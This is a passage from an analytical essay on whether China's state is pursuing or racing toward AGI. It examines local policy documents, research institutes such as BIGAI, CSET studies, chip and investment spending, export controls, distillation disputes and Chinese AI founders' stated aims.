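The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization followed in October 2023 with *上海市推动人工智能大模型创新发展若干措施（2023-2025年）* (2023), a set of measures on large models. Its stated purposes include creating an "innovation ecosystem for general AI". The Politburo had used the same Chinese words in two neighbouring clauses in April, and Shanghai's officials combined them into one phrase.

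The Shanghai programme that Johnson cites dates from April 2025. In *上海市经济和信息化委员会关于开展2025年新一代通用人工智能创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2025), the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization invited bids for work in five fields: AI in physical bodies, AI for science, spatial intelligence, swarm intelligence and brain-inspired intelligence. The tasks for AI in physical bodies include robot hands, joints and batteries. The commission wrote that general AI had "entered a new stage", which makes sense only if some form of it already exists.

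Nine days later the Shanghai Municipal Science and Technology Commission published a more academic call with the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. *关于发布2025年上海市“通用人工智能大模型”基础研究专项指南（第一批）的通知* (2025) includes research on robots that teach themselves new skills and on models that keep developing through feedback from their environment. Many AGI researchers would consider these ambitious subjects part of their field. The commission offered 500,000 yuan (about 70,000 dollars) for a one-year project and would fund at most two projects on each of these subjects. That could pay for a few junior researchers, but it would cover little of the cost of training a large model.

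After the State Council published AI Plus in August 2025, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization changed its vocabulary. In its *上海市经济信息化委关于贯彻落实国家“人工智能+”行动组织开展2025年度上海市“人工智能+”行动项目申报工作的通知* (2025), the commission follows the national headings closely and asks for at least 200 model applications by the end of 2027. The same officials had used AGI as the title of a call for projects only months earlier.

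Elsewhere the programmes look more like investment promotion. Anhui province had a three-year plan for general AI and helped run a competition with more than 300 project teams. Winners could get large subsidies if they moved their projects to the province. Inner Mongolia's competition attracted over 120 companies to Ulanqab, a city with a large data-centre business to promote.

### Institutes that want to build general intelligence

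The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, or BIGAI, is much better evidence of a real AGI aim. Zhu Songchun, a specialist in computer vision, founded it in September 2020 after 28 years in the United States. The city and the ministries of science and education support the non-profit institute. In its 2026 brochure, Zhu calls general AI the original and ultimate goal of AI research and a commanding height in technological competition. He wants machines that perceive, decide, learn and cooperate by themselves. The brochure also gives "artificial general intelligence" as the international name for the institute's field, so the ambiguity of the Chinese phrase doesn't matter here.

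Zhu's approach is "small data, big tasks". He considers training language models on enormous amounts of text a dead end. His institute instead puts an agent in a simulated world, gives it something like values, and expects it to find its own tasks and learn from relatively few examples, roughly as a child learns about cups and spills.

BIGAI's best-known result is Tongtong, a simulated little girl demonstrated in April 2024. The institute says she has the intelligence of a five- or six-year-old, based on a test it designed itself. It has also built simulators, a programming language for agents, and software for controlling robots. Its more modest commercial products include one that uses sound to detect metal leaks in six aluminium plants and another that helps teachers in more than 100 schools prepare lessons.

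Peking and Tsinghua universities run undergraduate classes in general AI, and in 2023 BIGAI began a joint doctoral programme in the field with leading universities, supported by the education ministry. According to CSET, the science ministry approved a national key laboratory for BIGAI and Peking University in October 2022. By then the central government was supporting AGI research under that name.

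Other state institutes have different ideas about the route:

- The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence works on large models. Its founder, Huang Tiejun, sees three paths, through data, physical bodies and imitation of the brain, and wants to combine them.
- At the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Zeng Yi is building a system from artificial neurons that communicate in timed pulses, as those in the brain do.
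- The same institute also developed Zidong Taichu, a large model that handles several kinds of data, with Huawei and a research institute in Wuhan.
- The Shanghai Innovation Institute, another state-backed laboratory, reported in September 2025 that its system had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Qian considers this close to recursive self-improvement, although the laboratory described it in terms of agents and AI Plus targets.

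### What CSET found in Wuhan and in the scientific literature

Most English-language research on these institutes comes from Hannas, formerly the CIA's senior expert on Chinese open sources, and his colleague Huey-Meei Chang. They have argued for years that China is pursuing AGI by several routes while Americans watch only language models. *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project* (Hannas and Chang, 2021) already described a state-backed attempt to gain a "first-mover advantage" by modelling human thought. In the 2017 plan, that phrase describes China's position in AI as a whole. It would be important evidence for a race if officials had used it about AGI.

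Their most systematic evidence is CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research*, from 2023. The team began with a dozen topics that might help AI become more general, including memory, reasoning and learning through a body. They searched for papers in Chinese and English, had a specialist judge the results, and then looked for other work by the same scientists and institutes. They found 850 papers from 2018 to 2022, by more than 2,000 authors. Chinese scientists were working on every topic, mostly in China and especially in Beijing.

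The method is good at finding people and institutes. Of 20 organisations that the team had identified in 2022 from their public statements about AGI, 17 also appeared in the papers. It's much weaker as a measure of national intent, for three reasons:

- **There is no comparison with other countries.** Perception, pattern recognition and reinforcement learning (training by reward) are ordinary subjects in AI departments everywhere, so a similar search would presumably find plenty of American or British papers.
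- **The team chose the papers for their relevance.** It excluded thousands of studies on applications, and acknowledges that the collection doesn't represent Chinese AI research in general. Only 61 papers discussed AGI without addressing one of the specific topics.
- **The share for Beijing is probably too high.** CSET attributes 587 papers, or 70 per cent, to five institutions there. But 587 is the sum of the five separate totals, so a paper by authors at two of them counts twice, and these institutions work together closely.

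Two later CSET studies look at where this research is going. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) presents leading Chinese scientists' reasons for thinking that language models alone won't produce general intelligence. Zhu compares progress with such models to climbing Everest when the aim is to reach the moon. Tang Jie, who founded the model developer Zhipu, is less dismissive and thinks there is still much to gain from making models larger, though that may not be enough. Several of the critics run laboratories devoted to alternatives, which gives them a professional interest in the limits of language models. Zhu's claim that these models lack mathematical reasoning also looks weaker now than when he made it.

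The study's most useful quotation is from Wu Zhaohui, who has been vice-minister of science and vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In March 2024 he said that China should explore the development of general AI by multiple paths. The Five-Year Plan's clause two years later uses nearly the same Chinese words in a different order. The similarity supports Qian's view that ideas about AGI have moved up from scientists to planners, and makes it seem less likely that the clause was a last-minute addition.

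The other study concerns Wuhan, where the Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced a "general AI platform" in May 2021. A computing centre opened there the same month with a capacity of 100 petaflops (one petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second). By September 2024 its capacity had reached 400 petaflops and it was serving about 300 companies, so it wasn't used only for AGI research. A second group, led by Peking University with Zhu as chief scientist, has built a "social simulator" that models how large numbers of people behave.

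*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) predicts that the simulator will help officials manage the city while the AI learns from residents and gradually becomes more general, and that it will spread across China if it works. The developers do talk about general AI, but the uses they describe are city management, early warning and monitoring the movement of people, which a local government would want even if the system never became more intelligent. The paper also cites the science foundation's guide as proof that the state backs the simulator, but the passage it quotes is about realistic simulation in general and doesn't mention Wuhan.

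Hannas and colleagues are more careful in their study of AI in physical bodies. They show that national and local governments have promoted the field since 2023, and that a 2024 Chinese grading guide has AGI as its highest stage. But they admit that nobody knows how much of this work will speed up AGI and how much will only produce better robots.

### Comparison with "two bombs, one satellite"

The Party has a historical model for concentrating national resources on a technology: the programme known in China as "two bombs, one satellite", which produced nuclear weapons, long-range missiles and the country's first satellite. China was still very poor when it tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, and launched the satellite in 1970.

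The state ran the programme by command. In 1962 the leadership created a special committee of vice-premiers and ministers under Premier Zhou Enlai. It could settle disputes between ministries and give the programme priority for factories and materials. The state assigned scientists to the project, and many of them disappeared from public life for years. The new national system is supposed to concentrate effort in the same way while giving companies and markets a larger role.

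| Feature | Two bombs, one satellite | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Devices that other countries had already built | Something with no agreed definition or known method |
| Command | One committee with power over ministries | Several ministries and many cities, with no publicly named body in charge |
| People | Assigned by the state | Free to choose between institutes and companies |
| Resources | First claim on scarce materials | Grants, competitions and shared computing centres |
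| Secrecy | Very strict | Many published papers and openly released models |
| Foreign pressure | The Soviet Union withdrew its experts in 1960 | The United States has restricted chip exports since 2022 |
| Scientists from abroad | Qian Xuesen, the rocket engineer, returned in 1955 | Zhu Songchun returned in 2020 |

BIGAI calls its way of working a "new national system". In its version, university professors explore freely, the institute combines their results into larger systems, and joint laboratories take these to industry. This arrangement involves nothing like Zhou's authority over the rest of the government. ChinaTalk concluded in early 2025 that Xi had praised this kind of mobilisation in general terms without applying it to AGI. The Five-Year Plan's "extraordinary measures" for chips and other core technologies are much closer to the older model.

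Mobilisation also works better when the goal is known to be achievable. Chinese physicists in 1960 knew that an atomic bomb was possible because four countries had tested one. Nobody knew in 2020 whether AGI was possible, so spreading small grants over several approaches was reasonable. That could change quickly if an American company built something that everyone accepted as AGI. Chinese leaders would then know that it could be done, and perhaps roughly how, as their predecessors did when they mobilised to build the bomb.

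### Which objections succeed

Critics of the Jamestown argument can say that local governments use fashionable words to attract money and approval. This is true of much of what cities and provinces wrote after April 2023. Shanghai's officials reused the Politburo's phrase within six months and later switched to "AI Plus", while the city of Beijing applied the term AGI to customer support. Such documents are poor evidence that any top leader wants AGI in the strong sense.

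But the objection fails for the earlier projects. Zhu founded BIGAI in 2020, Wuhan announced its platform in May 2021, and Beijing announced a "general AI innovation park" that November. CSET also dates the national key laboratory to before ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022. The Politburo had not yet used the phrase, so these officials weren't copying it. Ambitious scientists may have persuaded officials who had no firm views of their own, but the officials still provided buildings, money and official status.

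Another objection is that the institutes are small beside the companies, and the available figures suggest they are. The Wuhan institute that helped develop Zidong Taichu planned for 200 researchers, and the best-funded company in BIGAI's brochure has raised just over a billion yuan. But Zhu's method is supposed to need less data and computing power than a language model, so if he is right, a small institute could matter a great deal. Even so, a government that was convinced by his theory and in a hurry could have given him far more.

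Johnson describes an AGI race between political systems, and the most serious problem with his argument is that a research aim is not necessarily a race. None of his evidence shows that Chinese leaders expect the first country to reach AGI to gain a lasting advantage, or that they have redirected scarce resources because of that belief. Governments fund many kinds of long-term research without trying to beat anyone by a particular date. Zhu does write about global competition, but he is recruiting students and seeking support for his institute.

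Parts of the Chinese state have, however, supported work on AGI for six years, so the claim that the state has no interest in it is wrong. In BIGAI's case, they were paying for an attempt at human-like general intelligence. Whether this makes AGI a "state aim" depends on how much of the state has to share it. The science, education and industry ministries and several large cities have all supported general AI in some form, but the top leadership has so far done little more than approve of exploring it. If Xi did decide to race, he would already have specialised institutes, a national laboratory and several years of doctoral students.

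## What spending, chips and organisation reveal

Racing to AGI would take far more than specialised institutes and doctoral students. A government that believed the first country to build it would dominate the others should concentrate money, chips and people on the attempt, and take them from less important work if they were scarce. How China allocates these resources is therefore a stronger test of its leaders' beliefs than their speeches, because Xi can call for China to lead in a dozen fields at once, but a chip being used in one data centre can't be used in another.

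If Beijing held that belief, one would expect at least some of these signs:

- state money for frontier models on something like the scale of American spending;
- company investment that the state pushes beyond what customers would pay for;
- scarce chips going to one or two developers;
- a preference for the best chips available, wherever they come from;
- controls on leading researchers and on the release of the strongest models;
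- a single national project with authority over ministries and companies.

By late 2026 the state had clearly tightened its control over researchers. The other signs were weaker or missing.

### State money goes mostly to chips

The national chip fund, or Big Fund, began with 138.7 billion yuan. It raised another 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion ($47.5 billion) in 2024, according to ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. ChinaTalk links the second round to AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and the third to ChatGPT. American sanctions explain the timing at least as well, since Washington restricted Huawei's access to American technology in 2019 and China's access to advanced AI chips from 2022.

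The industry and finance ministries also set up a national AI fund with 60 billion yuan, or $8.2 billion (Ma and Tan, 2025, *China sets up 60b yuan national AI fund to accelerate tech innovation*). But Zhang (2025) found that the whole sum came from the third round of the chip fund, so adding the two funds together counts it twice. Tencent alone invested more than 60 billion yuan between July and September 2026.

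GZERO Media's *China announces a state-backed AI fund* puts a third fund at $138 billion, to come from local governments and private firms over 20 years. That is about $7 billion a year, shared between AI and the other technologies the fund covers.

Bank lending reveals little about what China's leaders expect from AGI. Six large state banks hold stakes in the third chip fund, and China Leadership Monitor describes a wider turn in state finance towards technological self-reliance. A loan to a chip factory or a robot maker serves that purpose as well as a loan to a company training large models, so lending could grow very rapidly even if the leadership expected little from AGI.

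The state investors in DeepSeek are more interesting, because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, talks openly about AGI. The company raised nearly $16 billion in late 2026, and The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that the investors include some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions. Registration records cited in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) list two state-owned telephone companies, China Mobile and China Telecom, along with Tencent, a battery maker, a social media company and several private investment firms. The hope of a good return is enough to explain the state's participation, since so many commercial investors joined the same deal.

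Sixty billion yuan is a small sum for an economy of China's size. A leadership that expected AGI to settle the balance of power could have found several times as much, even though Beijing has less money to spare than it used to. Government revenue fell in 2025 for the first time in over 30 years, excluding the pandemic, and the combined deficit reached a record 9 per cent of GDP, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026).

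### Company spending beside the American figure

Chinese companies spend far more on AI than the state's AI fund does, but far less than their American rivals. Between July and September 2026, Tencent's capital spending was $12.2 billion and Alibaba's was $7.5 billion (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). At that rate, the two companies together would spend about $79 billion in a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, about eight times as much, according to Brookings.

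The comparison leaves out ByteDance, which doesn't publish accounts. A commentator in Huxiu's *阿里+腾讯，一个季度在AI上砸了1000亿* (2026) guesses that it spends roughly as much as Tencent. If so, the three companies together would spend about $128 billion a year, a fifth of the American figure. The real gap is probably wider, because the Chinese totals include capital spending unrelated to AI. The same commentator puts AI's share at 80 per cent or more.

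The Chinese companies are spending heavily relative to their means. Tencent's capital spending was more than six times the figure a year earlier and equal to 39 per cent of its revenue. Alibaba's operations and investments together used 34.5 billion yuan more cash than they brought in, according to Rao (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*. Alibaba had earlier promised to spend more than 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud computing over three years, more than it had spent on them in the previous ten.

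None of this needs a push from the state. Alibaba attributes its cloud growth to AI developers and to customers in fields such as cars, finance and biotechnology. Eddie Wu, its chief executive, expects investment in AI computing to pay for itself within three years. He also told investors in November that Alibaba might lower its long-term computing targets and overall investment because governments were changing the rules on access to computing power. A cut for that reason would not mean that Alibaba wants AGI any less.

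### Low spending can show constraint or preference

Chinese companies had been able to rent American chips in other countries' data centres. Under the new American rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, a data centre needs a licence to supply "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for some American customers. Washington's stated aim is to stop companies from getting round existing controls (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026, where "super intelligence" refers to ordinary AI hardware).

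Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that training the next version of its Hunyuan model would now take longer. "It sets everyone back in China," he told analysts.

This is the main difficulty with judging intentions by spending. Suppose *D* is the amount a country wants to spend on frontier AI, and *L* is the most it can usefully spend with the chips it can get. Actual spending *S* is whichever is smaller:

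*S* = min(*D*, *L*)

If the supply of chips limits spending to $100 billion, a country that wants to spend $110 billion and one that wants to spend $600 billion will both spend $100 billion. Outsiders can tell only that each wanted to spend at least that much. They can tell how much a country wants to spend only if it spends less than the limit.

The gap between Chinese and American companies is therefore poor evidence that China isn't racing. Decisions that export controls don't force on Beijing are better evidence. These include the size of the state's AI fund and the lack of a central AGI project, which Beijing could start organising without American chips. They also include Beijing's limits on imports of Nvidia's H200 chip, which leave China with less computing power than it could have had.

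Beijing's fear of being cut off again looks more reasonable since Washington's November rule. Buying Chinese chips also helps Chinese factories improve, which raises *L* in later years. But in a race, these reasons would hold only if Beijing expected the race to last for years.

Chinese writers sometimes present the shortage as a choice. Yang Jianlei (2026), in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, a feature in the Party journal *Red Flag Manuscript*, urges China to free itself from what he calls the West's "aesthetics of brute force" (暴力美学), meaning piling up computing power and electricity. Yang, a computer scientist at Beihang University in Beijing, warns against "worship of large models" and wants smaller models for particular industries and more intelligence from each unit of computing.

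Yet Yang also writes that foreigners still control the supply of high-end training chips, and that this obstacle pushes China to look for another path. He lists abundant electricity first among China's advantages, which would be odd if he thought brute computing was a mistake, and he wants a concentrated effort on large models as well as on chips. His advice is sensible for a country short of chips, but it doesn't show what he or the Party would prefer if chips were plentiful. Yang also signed the article as a scholar, so it doesn't commit the leadership.

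Developers' choices are a better guide to their preferences when they have money. DeepSeek became famous for training good models cheaply, but Huxiu's commentator points out that after raising funds it first began building a large data centre. He concludes that the low-cost route past the Americans has failed. That conclusion may be premature, but DeepSeek's decision suggests that efficient Chinese companies also want more chips.

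### Who gets the chips, and what "extraordinary measures" cover

A shortage of advanced chips should make a government that is racing to build artificial general intelligence more willing to concentrate its supply. If there are only enough chips for one project of the largest size, dividing them among five companies means that none of them can run such a project. In China, Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek compete for chips and train rival models, and no published policy gives any of them priority.

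The computing policy in the National People's Congress' *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026) seems designed to share computing power. It calls for lower computing costs for small firms, for facilities run on market lines, and for governments to buy or rent computing services. It also calls for a national platform to monitor and schedule computing power, with common standards for pooling it. Officials could one day use such a platform to redirect chips to a single project, though its stated purpose is to match supply with demand.

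Officials have reportedly put more pressure on companies over whose chips they use. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission cites industry reports that, after DeepSeek trained its R1 model on Nvidia hardware, the authorities pushed it to train the successor on Chinese chips. DeepSeek tried Huawei's Ascend chips and ran into unstable performance, slow connections between chips and limitations in Huawei's software. If these reports are right, officials put self-reliance ahead of getting a strong model quickly, although they may not have expected the switch to cause so many problems.

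Wu says that Alibaba's own chips can already support training very large models. He has a commercial reason to say so, because Alibaba plans to list its chip division on the Hong Kong stock exchange. He also does not expect production to increase substantially until 2027 or 2028. Tencent's executives were confident that Chinese chips could run existing models, but not that they could train new ones on schedule.

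The strongest language in the Five-Year Plan concerns the same problem. The plan's "extraordinary measures" are for core technologies in six named fields:

- integrated circuits;
- industrial machine tools;
- high-end instruments;
- basic software;
- advanced materials;
- biomanufacturing.

The list ends with "and other key fields", which leaves room for additions, but it doesn't name AI models. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) is therefore misleading when it applies the phrase to AI and quantum technology, which appear in the plan's next section, on frontier research, where the wording is milder. Chips and basic software matter a great deal for AGI, but the list also includes biomanufacturing and machine tools, which matter much less. This suggests that the drafters were thinking about dependence on foreign suppliers in general.

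The plan doesn't define the measures. To interpret them, Trivium China used an article in *Study Times*, the Central Party School's newspaper, that compared them with American and European laws that use large subsidies and local-production requirements. Trivium China concludes that officials may now use a broader set of tools, but notes that none of that month's planning documents explicitly called for huge new subsidies. The passage in the plan also asks for a special mechanism to assign people to major tasks. This resembles how the state staffed its nuclear programme, but the tasks are the ones on the list.

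One line in the box on frontier research is more ambitious. The entry on brain science ends with an instruction to build (构建) "brain-inspired general intelligence systems". "Build" is a stronger verb than "explore", which the plan uses for general AI, and the line is evidence that the state wants to fund a particular route to some kind of general intelligence. But most of the entry is about understanding the brain and treating its diseases. The box's separate entry on AI begins with chips and software and doesn't mention general intelligence.

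### Researchers, open models and the missing national project

China's limits on who can leave the country look most like what a state in a race would do. Since early 2026 the authorities have restricted foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by the Ukrainian site InternetUA. In September Bloomberg's sources said the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed permission too, even for short trips. That month the government also issued exit bans for people it considers a danger to the country's industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

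Officials evidently regard these people as strategic assets. Their immediate worry seems to have been that foreigners would hire them or buy their companies. The American company Meta had paid $2 billion for Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, and Beijing later forced it to undo the purchase. But a government with no particular view about AGI would also have minded losing Manus if it wanted a strong AI industry.

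Beijing is less strict about models. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models, agents and computing clusters. Within days, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration needed to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The controls would still let foreigners use Chinese models through websites and apps. Beijing has given itself a way to stop the release of a very capable model, but so far it has let leading developers continue releasing theirs, which counts against the view that China's leaders see artificial general intelligence as a race to win.

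China has no publicly known national AGI project comparable to the one that built its atomic bomb. Sceptics often cite this as evidence that its leaders are not racing, but the United States has no such project either, and people still describe it as racing because its companies are. Chinese leaders could also leave the work to companies. But American companies can pay for a race themselves, while Chinese companies have much less money and fewer chips. If Beijing wanted them to win, it would probably have to make up some of the difference or make them combine their efforts, and it has done little of either.

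### The dispute over distillation

Chinese developers can also make up for a shortage of chips through distillation. A developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This can save much of the computing power needed to find good answers by trial and error. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models.

In early 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, in this case theirs. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission writes that the companies used fraudulent accounts and proxy services, and that Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu faced similar accusations. In September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported.

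How much distillation helped Chinese models is uncertain. Brookings considers it only a partial explanation for their performance, because Chinese laboratories also publish technical advances that leading American researchers recognise as genuine. Distillation also works only for abilities that the stronger model already has and that outsiders can observe.

The accusation fits a race and a follower's strategy equally well. A racing country with too few chips would want the fastest way to close the gap, and a follower would let someone else pay for the discovery and then copy it cheaply. A racing country would then put the computing power it had saved into research that could take it past the leader, while a follower would put it into products. Companies such as DeepSeek seem to do some of both.

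It's also unclear how much distillation reveals about the state, since companies have good commercial reasons to copy a better product. The commission notes that Chinese leaders have not pressed companies on training methods as they have on using domestic chips, which suggests that they tolerate distillation, but not that they ordered it. InternetUA mentions a report that China's internet regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot on suspicion of passing users' requests to Anthropic's Claude. The regulator may only have cared about Chinese data going abroad, but such an investigation doesn't fit easily with a centrally directed campaign to learn from Claude.

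### An illustration with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how much these gaps in the evidence should change someone's mind, based on how much more likely the gaps are if Beijing is racing than if it isn't. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

Suppose an analyst starts with a 30 per cent probability that Beijing is racing. Officials say very little about AGI. The analyst thinks this near-silence has a probability of 0.6 if they are racing, since they might want to hide it, and 0.95 if they aren't. The new probability is:

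(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.18 / 0.845 ≈ 21 per cent

Next the analyst considers the absence of a giant state project. If the probability of that absence is only 0.2 when China is racing and 0.9 when it is not, the estimated chance that China is racing falls from 21 to about 6 per cent. But a government short of chips might put off such a project even if it were racing. If chip limits raise the first probability from 0.2 to 0.7, the estimate falls only to about 17 per cent, and the missing project is much weaker evidence against a race.

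Secrecy has a similar effect, because a project may exist even if outsiders haven't seen one. Suppose any project, whatever its purpose, has a 50% chance of staying hidden. In the first case, the probability that there is no project during a race is 0.2, and the probability that there is a hidden one is half of 0.8, or 0.4. The probability of seeing nothing is therefore 0.6. The table applies the same calculation to both cases.

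| Assumption | Seeing no project if racing | Seeing no project if not racing | Estimate, starting from 21% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A race would probably produce a visible project | 0.2 | 0.9 | 6% |
| As above, but half of such projects stay hidden | 0.6 | 0.95 | 15% |
| Chip limits make a project unlikely even in a race | 0.7 | 0.9 | 17% |
| Chip limits apply, and half of projects stay hidden | 0.85 | 0.95 | 19% |
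| Every project would stay hidden | 1 | 1 | 21% |

The possibility of a secret programme can raise the estimate back to 21 per cent at most, because it is a reason to give less weight to the absence of a known project but is not evidence that one exists.

The conclusion also depends on the analyst's initial estimate. An analyst who starts with a 60 per cent probability that China is racing ends at about 17 per cent under the first assumption, or about 42 per cent if chip limits explain the missing project. Two careful people could therefore accept the same facts and still disagree about whether China is racing.

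The calculation also treats officials' silence about AGI and the lack of a visible AGI project as independent pieces of evidence. They may not be, because a government hiding such a project would presumably also stop its officials from talking about AGI. The second piece of evidence would then count for less than it does in the table.

### Could there be a secret programme?

China built its atomic bomb in secret, and a small AGI programme in a military or state laboratory could easily escape notice now. The travel restrictions wouldn't reveal it, since they would look the same whether officials were protecting a secret project or preventing another sale like that of Manus. The state could also divert some chips without attracting much attention, because the American controls would be an obvious explanation for a shortage at the big companies.

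A programme large enough to overtake the leading American laboratories would be much harder to hide. It would need a great many advanced chips, and China has few sources of them. It would also need experienced researchers, most of whom work for well-known companies and would have to leave their jobs or stop publishing. Tencent and Alibaba report their spending every quarter and answer investors' questions about it, so they would have to account for the lost business if the state took a large share of their computing power.

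## What Chinese AI companies say about AGI, and whether they speak for the state

Most of the people in China who could build AGI work for companies, and several founders have said outright that they are working towards it. Officials license these companies' models, invest in some of the companies and invite their founders to meetings, so how the state treats them may reveal something that its own documents don't.

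### Liang Wenfeng's "main quest"

Liang, the founder of DeepSeek, made his fortune from High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by computer. High-Flyer announced in April 2023 that it would "explore the essence of AGI", and created DeepSeek a month later. Fortune (2025) attributes the move partly to regulators' pressure on High-Flyer and the government's growing interest in advanced AI. In earlier interviews quoted by Sun (2025) in *What does the man behind DeepSeek want*, Liang said he wanted to reach the forefront of the technology and wasn't looking for quick money. He complained that Chinese investors and big companies had thought the gap with America was too large and suggested sticking to applications.

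Liang explained his plans at much greater length in May 2026, in an online meeting of nearly four hours with potential investors. A transcript leaked in July, but DeepSeek has not confirmed that it is genuine, according to Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*. There is separate evidence for his basic aim. A month before the leak, Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, cited a source who said Liang had repeatedly told investors that he was pursuing AGI. Bloomberg's reporters had also learned of a meeting where he promised to keep releasing open models along the way, according to Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*.

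The details do depend on the transcript. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, the founder calls AGI the "main quest" and admits that his team doesn't know how to reach it. He thinks the central problem is learning. Today's models get most of their knowledge from prepared data during training, and he wants models that keep learning afterwards. He expects AI research to eventually run on "self-iteration", after which AI systems would work out robotics for themselves.

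DeepSeek's conduct fits this description fairly well. Liang told the investors that management's tasks take up no more than half of his researchers' time, and that they can spend the rest on whatever interests them if computing power is available. DeepSeek put so little effort into its consumer products that it considered closing them in 2025, but it kept them because users were loyal. Liang also put about 20 billion yuan of his own money into the company's first outside funding round, which is hard to explain as an attempt to please officials.

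Liang doesn't sound like someone in a race, though. In the transcript he expects the United States to keep its lead in capability for now, while China pushes down the price of AI as it did with manufactured goods. ChinaTalk notes that a follower has reason to hope the race is far from over, and Liang was also trying to reassure investors. Still, China's most committed AGI founder apparently wants AGI for its own sake and doesn't expect the first country to reach it to shut out the others.

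### Alibaba, Zhipu and the rest of the industry

The boldest public statement is still the one Eddie Wu of Alibaba made in September 2025, when he named superintelligence as the final goal. According to the newsletter High Capacity, Wu defined AGI in a presentation as a system with "human-level general cognitive abilities", so he clearly used the term in the strong sense.

Alibaba's conduct is harder to interpret than DeepSeek's. It trains some of the world's most widely used open models, but it also sells cloud computing, makes smart glasses and is building AI agents into its consumer services. All of those businesses need better models, so Alibaba would spend much of the same money whether Wu sincerely wants superintelligence or is talking about it to promote the cloud business.

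Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, began as an offshoot of Tsinghua University. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, told the columnist Thorbecke that achieving AGI has been its mission since its founding in 2019. In November 2026 jacquesthibs reported that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". That could mean a model that writes and grades its own practice problems or, as a much bigger step, one that runs the whole training process without people.

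Leaders of other companies disagree about how near AGI is and whether to pursue it at all.

| Company | Speaker and date | Stated view | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin, chief executive, by early 2025 | AGI is "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years" | ChinaTalk |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie, chief executive, by early 2025 | The road to AGI is like the Long March, the Communists' retreat of 1934–35 | ChinaTalk |
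| ByteDance | The company, by 2026 | World models are one path to AGI | Qian |
| Tencent | Its chief AI scientist, by November 2026 | Recursive self-improvement is "a very plain idea" | jacquesthibs |
| Baidu | Robin Li, chief executive, by early 2025 | Today's best AI is "far from AGI", and the way there is unknown | ChinaTalk |
| Huawei | Ren Zhengfei, founder, by 2026 | China uses AI for practical problems, while Americans pursue AGI | Qian |

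AGI is at least a common term in China's AI industry. On 10 January 2026, Tsinghua and Zhipu held a conference in Beijing called AGI-Next. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* lists keynote speakers from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, said the gap between Chinese and American models "may not have narrowed", according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*.

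Brookings observes that Chinese companies discuss AGI less than American ones, and names only Liang and Wu as exceptions. The table suggests there are more. But Brookings has a point about emphasis, because most of these companies sell products to the public or to businesses and compete hard on price.

The models that companies build are better evidence of their aims than how often their founders mention AGI. Just before a Shanghai conference in July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) places it third on one public ranking, behind two of Anthropic's Claude models. The Wire China, which had dismissed the race in 2025, wrote in 2026 that Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.2 had shocked people who thought Chinese laboratories weren't focused on the frontier. It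 blamed the surprise on analysts who had taken Beijing's interest in AI adoption as a sign that nobody in China believed in AGI.

Building a frontier model doesn't prove that a company believes in AGI either, since it may just want to win customers. The two motives are hard to separate in MiniMax's case. Its founder talks about AGI, and AI writes most of its new code, but Qian found that its Chinese peers regard it as purely commercial.

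### Self-improvement, with or without superintelligence

American companies increasingly expect AI to build better AI. Sam Altman wants OpenAI to have a fully automated system in 2028 for creating the next generation of models. If each generation speeds up work on the next, a company that starts a few months early could keep increasing its lead. Much of the American belief in a decisive advantage depends on this possibility.

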